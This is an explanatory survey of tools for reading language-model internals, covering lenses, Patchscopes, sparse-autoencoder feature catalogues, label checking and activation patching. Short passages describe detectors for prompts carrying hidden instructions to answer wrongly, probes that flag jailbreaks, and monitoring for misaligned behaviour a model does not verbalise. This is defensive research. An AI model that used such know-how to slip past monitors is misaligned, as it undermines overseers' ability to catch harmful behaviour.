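In the example, the divergence is about 2 bits without the translator and zero with it. The training target is the model's own prediction, not the true next word, so a translator can't lower its loss by predicting the text better than the model does. Each translator starts as the identity, so at first it is a plain logit lens. Training a full set took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

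The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much less bias. It also produced readable predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so it may not be necessary to train new translators for every fine-tuned model.

Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the better readings were useful. For each test question, they counted how many layers the model needed before its top answer stopped changing, and compared this with how late in training the model had settled on its answer. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of those 8, it was 0.41 with the tuned lens and −0.10 with the logit lens.

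Readings from intermediate layers can also be used to detect prompts containing a hidden instruction to give a wrong answer. On one set of yes/no questions, a detector using the tuned lens separated these from normal prompts perfectly, with a score of 1.00 where 0.5 is chance. The same detector scored 0.61 with the logit lens. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual the middle layer's hidden states were, matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of nine tasks.

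### What a translator can add

A trained translator might pick up information in the stream that the model never uses, like the tense information in the translation study described earlier. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most affected the lens. They erased each direction by setting it to its average value, then measured the effect on the lens and on the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This is good evidence that the lens and the model rely on similar information, though only for a small model.

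A translator can also add information that isn't in the hidden state. Even if it could decode nothing from the hidden state, its bias $b_\ell$ could still push the lens towards the model's average output, in which common tokens dominate, so a reading of "the" at an early layer might come from the translator.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* to argue that models guess common words first and refine those guesses later. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these early guesses changed by the last layer. The logit lens gave nearly the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its inability to decode those layers.

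To test whether the tuned lens had created the pattern, they retrained it with the influence of the token "the" on the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so the pattern is unlikely to come from training that overemphasised common tokens. But a translator that can decode little from an early state should still favour common tokens, because they are the best guess without context. The result supports the claim that early layers contain little usable information about the next word. It is weaker evidence that the model itself guesses there, because later layers never see the translator's output.

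Their patching experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use a lens. While a model answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from a film-review task. The model still answered A, B, C or D after replacements in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after replacements in later ones. The tuned lens correctly predicted the layer where this switch happened in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, the newest of the four models. In Llama3-8B, "neutral" ranked among the top tokens in the middle layers although it wasn't one of the options, which pushed the lens's estimate of the switch to a later layer.

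### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a lens that is not trained to match the model's output, as *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026) reports. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the stream at one layer changes the final stream. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) gives the definition:

$$J_\ell=\text{average of }\ \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}$$

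Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_L(t')$ is the final stream at position $t'$. The average is over thousands of prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t' \ge t$. The lens multiplies the stream by $J_\ell$ before the usual normalisation and output step. In the swapped example, $J_1$ would be the same swap matrix that the tuned lens has to learn. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, the result is the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can show words the model may use further on, not only the next token.

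*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the Jacobian lens's developers argue that the tuned lens finds correlations instead of causes. When a model has to work through an unstated step, the tuned lens tends to skip it and show the final answer. For example, to name the currency of the country that contains the Colosseum, the model must first identify Italy. Because the tuned lens is trained only to match the model's output, training rewards it for turning signs of "Italy" into "euro" if the two often occur together.

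The Jacobian lens uses one average matrix for all prompts, but a transformer is nonlinear, so the true effect of a change depends on the prompt. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the averaged reading reflects the model's general tendency to say a word, not the word's role in a particular prompt. The matrix is also specific to one checkpoint. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model internals, hosts ready-made lenses for several models, but its Gemma lens came from the base model, so *Silent Dissent* (2026) fitted a new one for an experiment on the instruction-tuned version.

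The choice of lens doesn't always affect a study's conclusions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on using open models to explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant difference. This check was exploratory and used a single training run per lens.

### Ecco: following a token's rank

*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) presents a Python library that displays logit-lens readings in a notebook. It can list the ten most likely tokens after each layer, or show how the model's final choice ranks at every layer. A rank is easier to follow than a probability when the token starts thousands of places down the list, but it doesn't show how close the tokens' probabilities are.

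Alammar's *Finding the Words to Say* (2021) gives an example from DistilGPT-2, a model with six layers. Given a string of 1s and commas, the model predicted another "1". This token's rank after each layer was 31, 7, 5, 1, 1 and 1. After the second layer, when it ranked 7th, its probability was 0.03%. The probability later rose to about 100%, then fell to about 60% at the last layer, while its rank stayed at 1.

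In another example, a larger GPT-2 model continued a list of European Union countries and included Chile. Ecco showed that Chile ranked only 43rd at the final layer, while the other countries the model generated were in the top three. The program had picked Chile by random sampling, so Alammar attributes the mistake mainly to the sampling method and not to the model. This diagnosis is reliable because it uses the final layer, where the lens is exact.

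Ecco can also compare how two candidate tokens rank at each layer. For "The keys to the cabinet", DistilGPT-2 correctly ranked "are" above "is" at the last layer, but the five earlier layers ranked "is" higher. Alammar asks why those layers fail. One possibility is that the lens ranks "is" higher there whatever the subject. In a test of gender bias, the first five layers similarly ranked "man" above "woman" for both doctors and nurses, and only the last layer put "woman" first for nurses. Neither display shows whether the model computed the final ranking late or computed it earlier in a form the lens can't read.

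### InTraVisTo: decoding, flow and editing

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, let the user choose how to decode a hidden state. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. Mistral and Llama models can have two different matrices. Brunello and colleagues found that early layers are easier to read with the input matrix and later ones with the output matrix, so by default their tool blends the two according to depth:

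$$W^{(\ell)}=\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)W_{\text{in}}^{\top}+\frac{\ell}{L}\,W_{\text{out}}$$

Intermediate layers can be decoded without training by blending the model's input and output matrices in proportion to depth. At layer 8 of 32, for example, the blend is three quarters input matrix and one quarter output matrix. This assumes that the model's coordinates shift at a constant rate across layers, which nothing in a transformer's design ensures. The early-layer cells in the resulting grid also tend to show the input token, so the grid doesn't trace the model's predictions across layers as a tuned lens's grid does.

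The user can decode the whole stream or only what attention or the feed-forward network adds to it. LM-Debugger, covered in a later section, also offers a lens view.

InTraVisTo's second display is a Sankey diagram, whose band widths represent amounts of flow. Starting from the output, the tool divides the flow at each layer in proportion to vector length. If attention adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 9, attention gets 10% of the flow. The tool then splits this share among earlier positions using attention weights averaged over heads. The diagram therefore shares two weaknesses with attention displays. It ignores the direction of the vectors, and it can give an attention sink a wide band.

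Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on Mistral-7B, which they asked to reverse the digits of 13843234. The model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping the 8 and the 3. At the position of the error, the feed-forward output around layer 29 decoded to "8", the correct digit, but this block received only 1.7% of the flow. Brunello and colleagues suggest that the model computed the correct digit but did not carry it through to the output.

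They tested this by editing the state. The tool measures how far the state $h$ points along the old token's unit vector $e_{\text{old}}$, removes that component and adds the same amount of the new token's vector:

$$h'=h+(h\cdot e_{\text{old}})(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})$$

For $h=(3,1)$, $e_{\text{old}}=(1,0)$ and $e_{\text{new}}=(0,1)$, the result is (0, 4). After they inserted an "8" in this way, the model wrote 432348313, which had the swapped digits correct but an extra 3 at the end. The edit confirms that this state influences the output. It is weak evidence about the cause of the original error, because adding a token's vector shortly before the output step would tend to produce that token anyway.

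A state taken from another run is a more natural replacement. In *PatchLens*, a browser tool, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) let the user drag a cell from one prompt's lens grid onto another's. In their example, the lens decoded the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranking "France" first and "Paris" third. Dragging that state into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The lens reading alone could not have shown that the state was enough to change the answer. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear near the top of the ranking.

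### Patchscopes: decoding a state with another prompt

All the lenses above produce a ranked list of single tokens. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) gets longer descriptions by letting the model decode its own hidden state. The method runs the model on a source prompt and saves the state at one layer and position. It then runs the model on a second prompt, replaces a placeholder's state with the saved one, and lets the model continue the text. The second prompt determines what the model reads out of the state. "The capital of X is", for instance, prompts the model to name a country's capital.

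To recover the next-token prediction, "Patchscopes" uses a prompt that repeats random tokens, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; x". The paper compares this prompt with the logit lens and a tuned lens on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 onwards, the repetition prompt matched the model's final prediction more often than either lens did. In earlier layers, all three did poorly. The comparison is a little unfair to the tuned lens, because the paper fits the lens's translators to reproduce the final hidden state, whereas Belrose and colleagues train theirs to reproduce the final probabilities.

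The method is most informative about how a model combines the words of a name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a prompt that lists names with descriptions. With states from the first two layers, Vicuna 13B wrote "Country in the United Kingdom". By layer 5, it described the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales, and at layer 6 it described Diana herself. The state at "Wales" had apparently incorporated the earlier words layer by layer. Google PAIR has an interactive version of this experiment.

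Patchscopes also beat trained classifiers at extracting facts on 6 of 12 tasks. For naming a company's chief executive, Patchscopes reached 48% accuracy and the classifier 5%. However, a Patchscope was scored as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for any choice of target layer, while the classifier made only one prediction.

In another experiment, they moved the model's state for "the company that created Visual Basic Script" into the question about that company's current CEO. Across 46 two-step questions, accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, compared with 36% when they asked the model to reason step by step. They again counted a question as correct if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and they knew in advance where to split each question. The experiment shows that the model often had the information connecting the two steps but failed to use it, and this matters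 more here than the accuracy.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information that the saved state did not contain. These layers no longer have access to the source prompt, but they can still use what the model learned in training. For example, the model might write about Diana from a state that contained only "Princess of Wales". A simple check would be to patch in the state from that shorter phrase. Natural language autoencoders, covered in a later section, also turn hidden states into text, but they use models trained for the purpose.

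Ghandeharioun and colleagues also patched states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B. This generally improved the descriptions but made them harder to interpret, because the larger model may add facts that the smaller one never learned.

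## Browsing neurons and learned features

The lenses in the previous section mostly describe a hidden state by the tokens it makes likely, so they reveal little about properties that no single token represents, such as whether a text is a contract or a joke. Another approach is to pick one neuron and collect the texts that activate it. Several websites and tools present the results as a catalogue with a page for each neuron or feature.

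### Building a neuron page

To build a neuron page, a program runs the model on a large collection of texts and records the neuron's activation at every token. It keeps the ten or twenty texts with the highest peak activation and shades each token by its activation. A person then reads the texts and infers what they share. If they are full of words like "violin", "tempo" and "sonata", the neuron apparently responds to music.

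Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the answer can depend on the collection. They used "neuron" for one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state at the marker that opens each input, a vector that serves as a summary of the sentence. For neuron 221, three collections suggested three different meanings:

| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
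|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat |

To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets. They also both saw one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which mixes all 768 coordinates in arbitrary proportions. A clear pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore no evidence that the model treats the neuron as a unit. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four collections.

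Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so their highest-scoring sentences do too. Within a region, neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things, so the top ten resemble one another whatever the direction represents. People also see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators reported almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

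The result applies most directly to coordinates of a hidden state, which are less likely than feed-forward neurons to be meaningful individually. But the method has the same weakness for any unit, because ten extreme examples from one dataset show little about how the unit usually behaves. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking several datasets, and some later tools also include texts that activate the unit only weakly.

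### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts even within one collection. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction.

Suppose an activation vector has two numbers and the model tracks three topics: music at (0.8, 0.6), tax at (0.8, −0.6) and rain at (−1, 0). The first coordinate is 0.8 for both music and tax, so its page in a neuron browser would mix the two. The second coordinate still distinguishes them, as long as few topics are present at once. A text about both music and tax would give (1.6, 0), which is also −1.6 times the rain vector.

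### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder converts an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder converts the list back:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the active features' directions (plus a constant). Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, weighted by $\lambda$:

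$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\Big]$$

In the example, let $x$ be (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the music direction. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three true directions, and the encoder's bias is −0.6 for each feature:

| Feature | Direction | Direction · $x$ | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| music | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| tax | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.56 | 0 |
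| rain | (−1, 0) | −1.60 | 0 |

Only the music feature is active, and the reconstruction is 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.12, 0.84). With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.36 (reconstruction error) + 0.14 (penalty) = 0.50. Without the bias, the tax feature would be active too, which would lower the reconstruction error to 0.31 but raise the penalty to 0.26, for a total of 0.57. Training therefore favours the sparser answer, even though it makes the reconstruction 30% too short. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest activations.

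Researchers train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activations using as few directions at a time as they can. The loss doesn't refer to concepts, but researchers hope that the directions learned this way are also the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount how this approach first produced features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers, and how companies then applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

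### Neuronpedia's feature pages

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, the main public catalogue of features and other vectors. Users can search its more than 50 million entries by label, or enter a text to see which entries it activates. Later sections cover the site's attribution graphs and its page that translates activations into text.

A typical feature page has a short label, the texts that activate the feature most, and its density, which is the share of tokens that activate it. It also lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. These lists come from applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction, so they share its weakness at early layers. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, users can vote on a label, propose their own, or enter text to see whether it activates the feature. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple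 of the feature's direction to its activations as it generates text.

A feature's label describes the text that activates it, while its token lists suggest which words it makes more likely next, so the two may not match. Neuronpedia labels one feature "documentation links and related topics". The feature promotes tokens such as "Introduction", "Installation" and "Concepts", but suppresses "documentation" and "official". Another feature, from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, has a similar label but promotes fragments such as "ENCH" and "argout", which don't support the label. For that feature's page, Neuronpedia ran 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature activated on only about 160 of them, a density of 0.005%, and its label had no score.

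### Labels written and scored by language models

There are millions of pages, too many for people to read, so language models write most of the labels. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to label neurons, and others extended it to features. The labeling model receives only a small sample. In *np_max-act-logits*, one of Neuronpedia's methods, it receives the 24 tokens around each peak activation, the peak token itself and the ten tokens the feature promotes most.

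Researchers then score a label by how well it predicts activations. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that most activated a feature and asked it to describe the feature. They then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and had it predict which ones did. The score was the share of correct predictions, so chance is 0.5.

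Labels that are too broad can still score well on this test. If a feature responds only to the word "hereby", the label "legal text" would still distinguish the texts that activate it from random ones almost perfectly. A finer test marks individual tokens and uses the label to predict whether those tokens activated the feature.

### ConceptViz: starting from a concept

A feature page is useful once someone has found the right feature. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a tool for finding features that starts from a concept the user names. They demonstrate it on Gemma-2-2b, using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers.

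ConceptViz converts the query and all the feature labels into vectors and finds the labels closest to the query. It ranks the layers by how many of the closest 10, 100 and 1,000 labels they contain, then averages the three ranks. After choosing a layer, the user sees its features on a map, grouped by topic. Both the search and the map use the labels rather than the features' own directions, so the search may miss a mislabelled feature and the map will show it in the wrong place.

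ConceptViz helps users catch bad labels by plotting each sample text's activation against its similarity to the label. In one example, a user searched for "plant" and opened feature 983 in layer 4, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One text activated the feature strongly but had little to do with the label, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature apparently responded to the word as well as to vegetation.

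The user then steered the model with this feature on a prompt about entering a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produced more mentions of plants, and suppressing it shifted the text towards feelings and surroundings. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but a prompt without a garden would have been a harder test.

Li and colleagues also tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who already knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then explored a concept of their own. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and their willingness to use the tool again. Li and colleagues did not report how often the students found the right feature, and they did not compare ConceptViz with Neuronpedia or any other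 tool.

### DECODE: checking the labels by hand

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *DECODE* that automatic labelling has become a closed loop. One language model writes a label and another grades it, with no correct answer to check it against. A low score doesn't show whether the label is bad or the feature has no clear meaning. Their tool, DECODE, brings a person back into the process.

They applied it to 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b. Each feature comes with 20 texts, five from each quarter of its activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each label every feature, and each label gets three scores. The first two come from the whole-text and token tests described above, with Llama as the judge. The third compares the label's vector with those of the texts.

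DECODE also measures how far the three labels agree. It splits them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each label has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. With $N$ labels, the agreement score is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{n_k-1}{N-1}\,w_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of labels represented in group $k$ and $w_k$ is the total weight of its phrases. If two of three one-phrase labels mention music and the third mentions weddings, the music group contributes ½ × 2 = 1 and the wedding group nothing, so $S$ is 0.33. If all three mention music, $S$ is 1.

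The expert works through three stages and sorts every feature into one of five categories:

1. **Compare similar features.** The expert looks at pairs with similar decoder directions and marks *incoherent splitting* where two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.
2. **Check the labels.** The expert reads the texts, decides what they share and compares this with the labels. If they match, the feature is *well explained*.
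3. **Find the cause of each failure.** *Missed syntax* means the labels overlook a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix. *Missed context* means they overlook a topic or tone. *Noisy activation* means the texts have nothing in common, which is a fault of the sparse autoencoder and not of the labels.

In the case study, one expert found an incoherent split between features 13143 and 13256. Feature 13143 responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which activated feature 13256. Each feature's label was accurate on its own, so the expert could see the problem only by viewing the two side by side.

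An expert can inspect only a small fraction of the features, so DECODE trains a classifier on the expert's judgements and uses it to judge the rest. It first suggests typical examples for the expert to judge, then ones the classifier is unsure about, and finally ones where two other classifiers disagree with it. In the second and third stages, the classifier uses 11 numbers per feature instead of reading the texts. These numbers summarise the label scores, the agreement between labels and the activations. DECODE's judgements of features that no expert has inspected therefore still depend partly on the scores it was built to check.

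### What three experts found with DECODE

Three interpretability researchers each used DECODE for about two hours. They gave 88, 85 and 106 features a final category by hand, and the classifier did the rest:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
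| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

Based on all three totals, about 45% of the features seem to have no coherent meaning. If so, better prompts for the labelling models would fix few of the failures, and researchers would have to retrain the sparse autoencoder. But the totals are not fully independent, because the experts used the same kind of classifier on the same measurements.

To check the categories, one of the researchers who built DECODE labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled them too, and the researcher could read its reasons before deciding. This reference is therefore one informed opinion, and a language model helped to form it. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

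| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, hand and classifier labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier labels only | 0.23–0.29 |

The experts and their classifiers identified 67–87% of the noisy features in the reference set, compared with 10% for the automatic scores, which rated most of the noisy features as well explained. But the automatic scores identified more of the features that really were well explained.

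The combined result of 0.62 is less encouraging than it looks because it contains no classifier labels; every feature in the reference set had a hand label from at least one expert. For the other 16,151 features, the best available guide is the 0.23–0.29 in the last row. Kim and colleagues think this is pessimistic, since DECODE deliberately sends experts the hard cases. They consider the labels good enough to identify the main type of failure but not to diagnose individual features.

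One expert read the grouped labels before the texts and later reversed three decisions as a result. The two who read the texts first made no such reversals. None of the experts relied much on the scores. One wanted to type in a text to see whether a feature activated, which Neuronpedia and ConceptViz allow but DECODE does not.

### Missing and split concepts

The "sta" example resembles a known fault called feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that activate another feature instead. Someone using the first feature to find words starting with "sta" would miss every instance of "state". Two features may also split a concept into useful subtypes, which is not a fault.

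Concepts that are missing altogether are harder to identify, because nobody has a list of a real model's features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore used artificial activations with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, combined about 20 at a time to make each activation, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on the results.

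When all features were equally common, the type that keeps a fixed number of activations per input recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the best type recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. A catalogue built this way could look complete but lack most of the rare concepts, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

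They also trained partly random sparse autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The labels for its features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder, and it did about as well as the normal one at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. A high label score is therefore poor evidence that training has found the model's own features.

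This version was only partly random, however, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 58%, from 85% with normal training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

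### Google DeepMind's reassessment

A team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders and released a large public set for Gemma 2. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether the autoencoders' features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others.

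The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation vector and learns the weights from labelled examples. It was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single feature could not fit the training data. A detector that combined about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the sparse autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

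The features did help in one way, by showing that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team corrected this, though Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without sparse autoencoders, given more time. Partly because of other disappointing results, they made improving the method a lower priority but kept it as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress.

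### Replies to the criticism

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods beat them at detecting or changing a concept the researcher already has in mind. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the same distinction reconciles the positive and negative results on sparse autoencoders.

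If they are right, ConceptViz is designed for the less promising use, because its users start with a concept. Someone who wants to detect negative emotions reliably would probably do better to label some examples and train a probe. ConceptViz can still help users who have no labelled examples, or who want to see which related concepts the model separates.

Discovery is also difficult because there are so many activations to read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour but notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. It describes an experiment that averages the residual stream over a whole conversation turn before training the sparse autoencoder. If 50 features are active per token, a 300-token reply produces 15,000 activations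 with the usual method and 50 with this one.

In one example, a model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When the task was to pick the right turn from ten, accuracy was 74% with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, because ordinary features often contain specific words from the text. Here too, a language model did the grading.

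Anthropic's team has since moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Other groups continue to release sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia now has sets for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3.

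## Tracing one prediction through a transformer

A feature page shows what activates a feature across many texts, but not whether the feature affected one prediction. To explain a single output, a tool has to find the components that contributed to it and the connections between them. Researchers call such a network a circuit.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is an intervention that replaces one activation with its value from a run of the same model on a slightly different prompt.

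A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the original again with one activation copied in from the altered run. The usual measure $m$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

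$$\text{effect}=\frac{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{altered}}}$$

With invented numbers for three attention heads:

| Run | Mary − John | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3.0 | |
| Altered prompt | −3.0 | |
| Original, with head A's output from the altered run | 0.0 | 50% |
| Original, with head B's output from the altered run | 2.7 | 5% |
| Original, with head C's output from the altered run | 3.6 | −10% |

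Head A has a large effect on this prediction, and head B has almost none. Head C was suppressing the right answer, since the model favours "Mary" more strongly without that head's original output. The effects need not add up to 100%, because each change also alters the outputs of later components.

Every patch requires another run of the model. The sentence has 14 tokens, so patching all 144 heads and 12 feed-forward networks of the small GPT-2 at each token would take 2,184 runs. A program called ACDC automates the work by testing connections one at a time and deleting those that make little difference, but each test still requires a run.

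Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the measure:

$$\text{estimated drop in } m=(x_{\text{original}}-x_{\text{altered}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}$$

Suppose head A's output is (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 2) on the altered one, and the gradient is (1, −1). The outputs differ by (2, −1), so the estimated drop is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, which matches the table. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this method scores every connection in a single forward and backward pass. The estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly with the activation. A more careful version averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, which takes proportionally longer.

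Patching can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. If a component does the same job in both, its activations are nearly the same, so copying one changes little even if the model could not answer without that component. The result therefore depends on the altered prompt. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) discuss prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should give a number above 32. An earlier patching study used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads responsible for the comparison were just as important for 01, since the model still has to avoid 00, but were less important when the starting year ended in 00. They measured importance with their own scoring method, so their results show that the two contrasts differ, but not how much a patching result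 would change.

### The LM Transparency Tool

Ferrando and Voita's method needs no altered prompt and only one run. It relies on the fact that the residual stream at any point is a sum of vectors, $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$, and scores each vector by how close it is to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j)=\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\;0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives the importance. For example, with three vectors that add up to (4, 2):

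| Vector | Distance from (4, 2) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 57% |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| (0, −1) | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Within an attention layer, the method scores each head's weighted value vector separately for each position, so a large attention weight on a small vector does not overstate that position's contribution.

The program then works backwards from the final vector at the last position. It keeps every incoming vector whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 4%, then moves to the positions and layers those vectors came from and repeats the step until it reaches the input tokens. The connections it kept form the route.

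*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) shows these routes in a browser. It draws token positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, with lines for attention and squares for feed-forward networks. Clicking a line shows which head contributed most to it, along with that head's attention map and a map of its contributions. Clicking a square lists the neurons that contributed most, and clicking a point on the residual stream gives a logit-lens reading. Earlier tools such as LM-Debugger, covered in a later section, could show which tokens a component promotes but not whether the component mattered for the prediction. Tufanov and colleagues tested their tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters. They suggest using it to find components that amplify bias or to check whether a model calculates an answer or remembers it, but include no case study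 of either.

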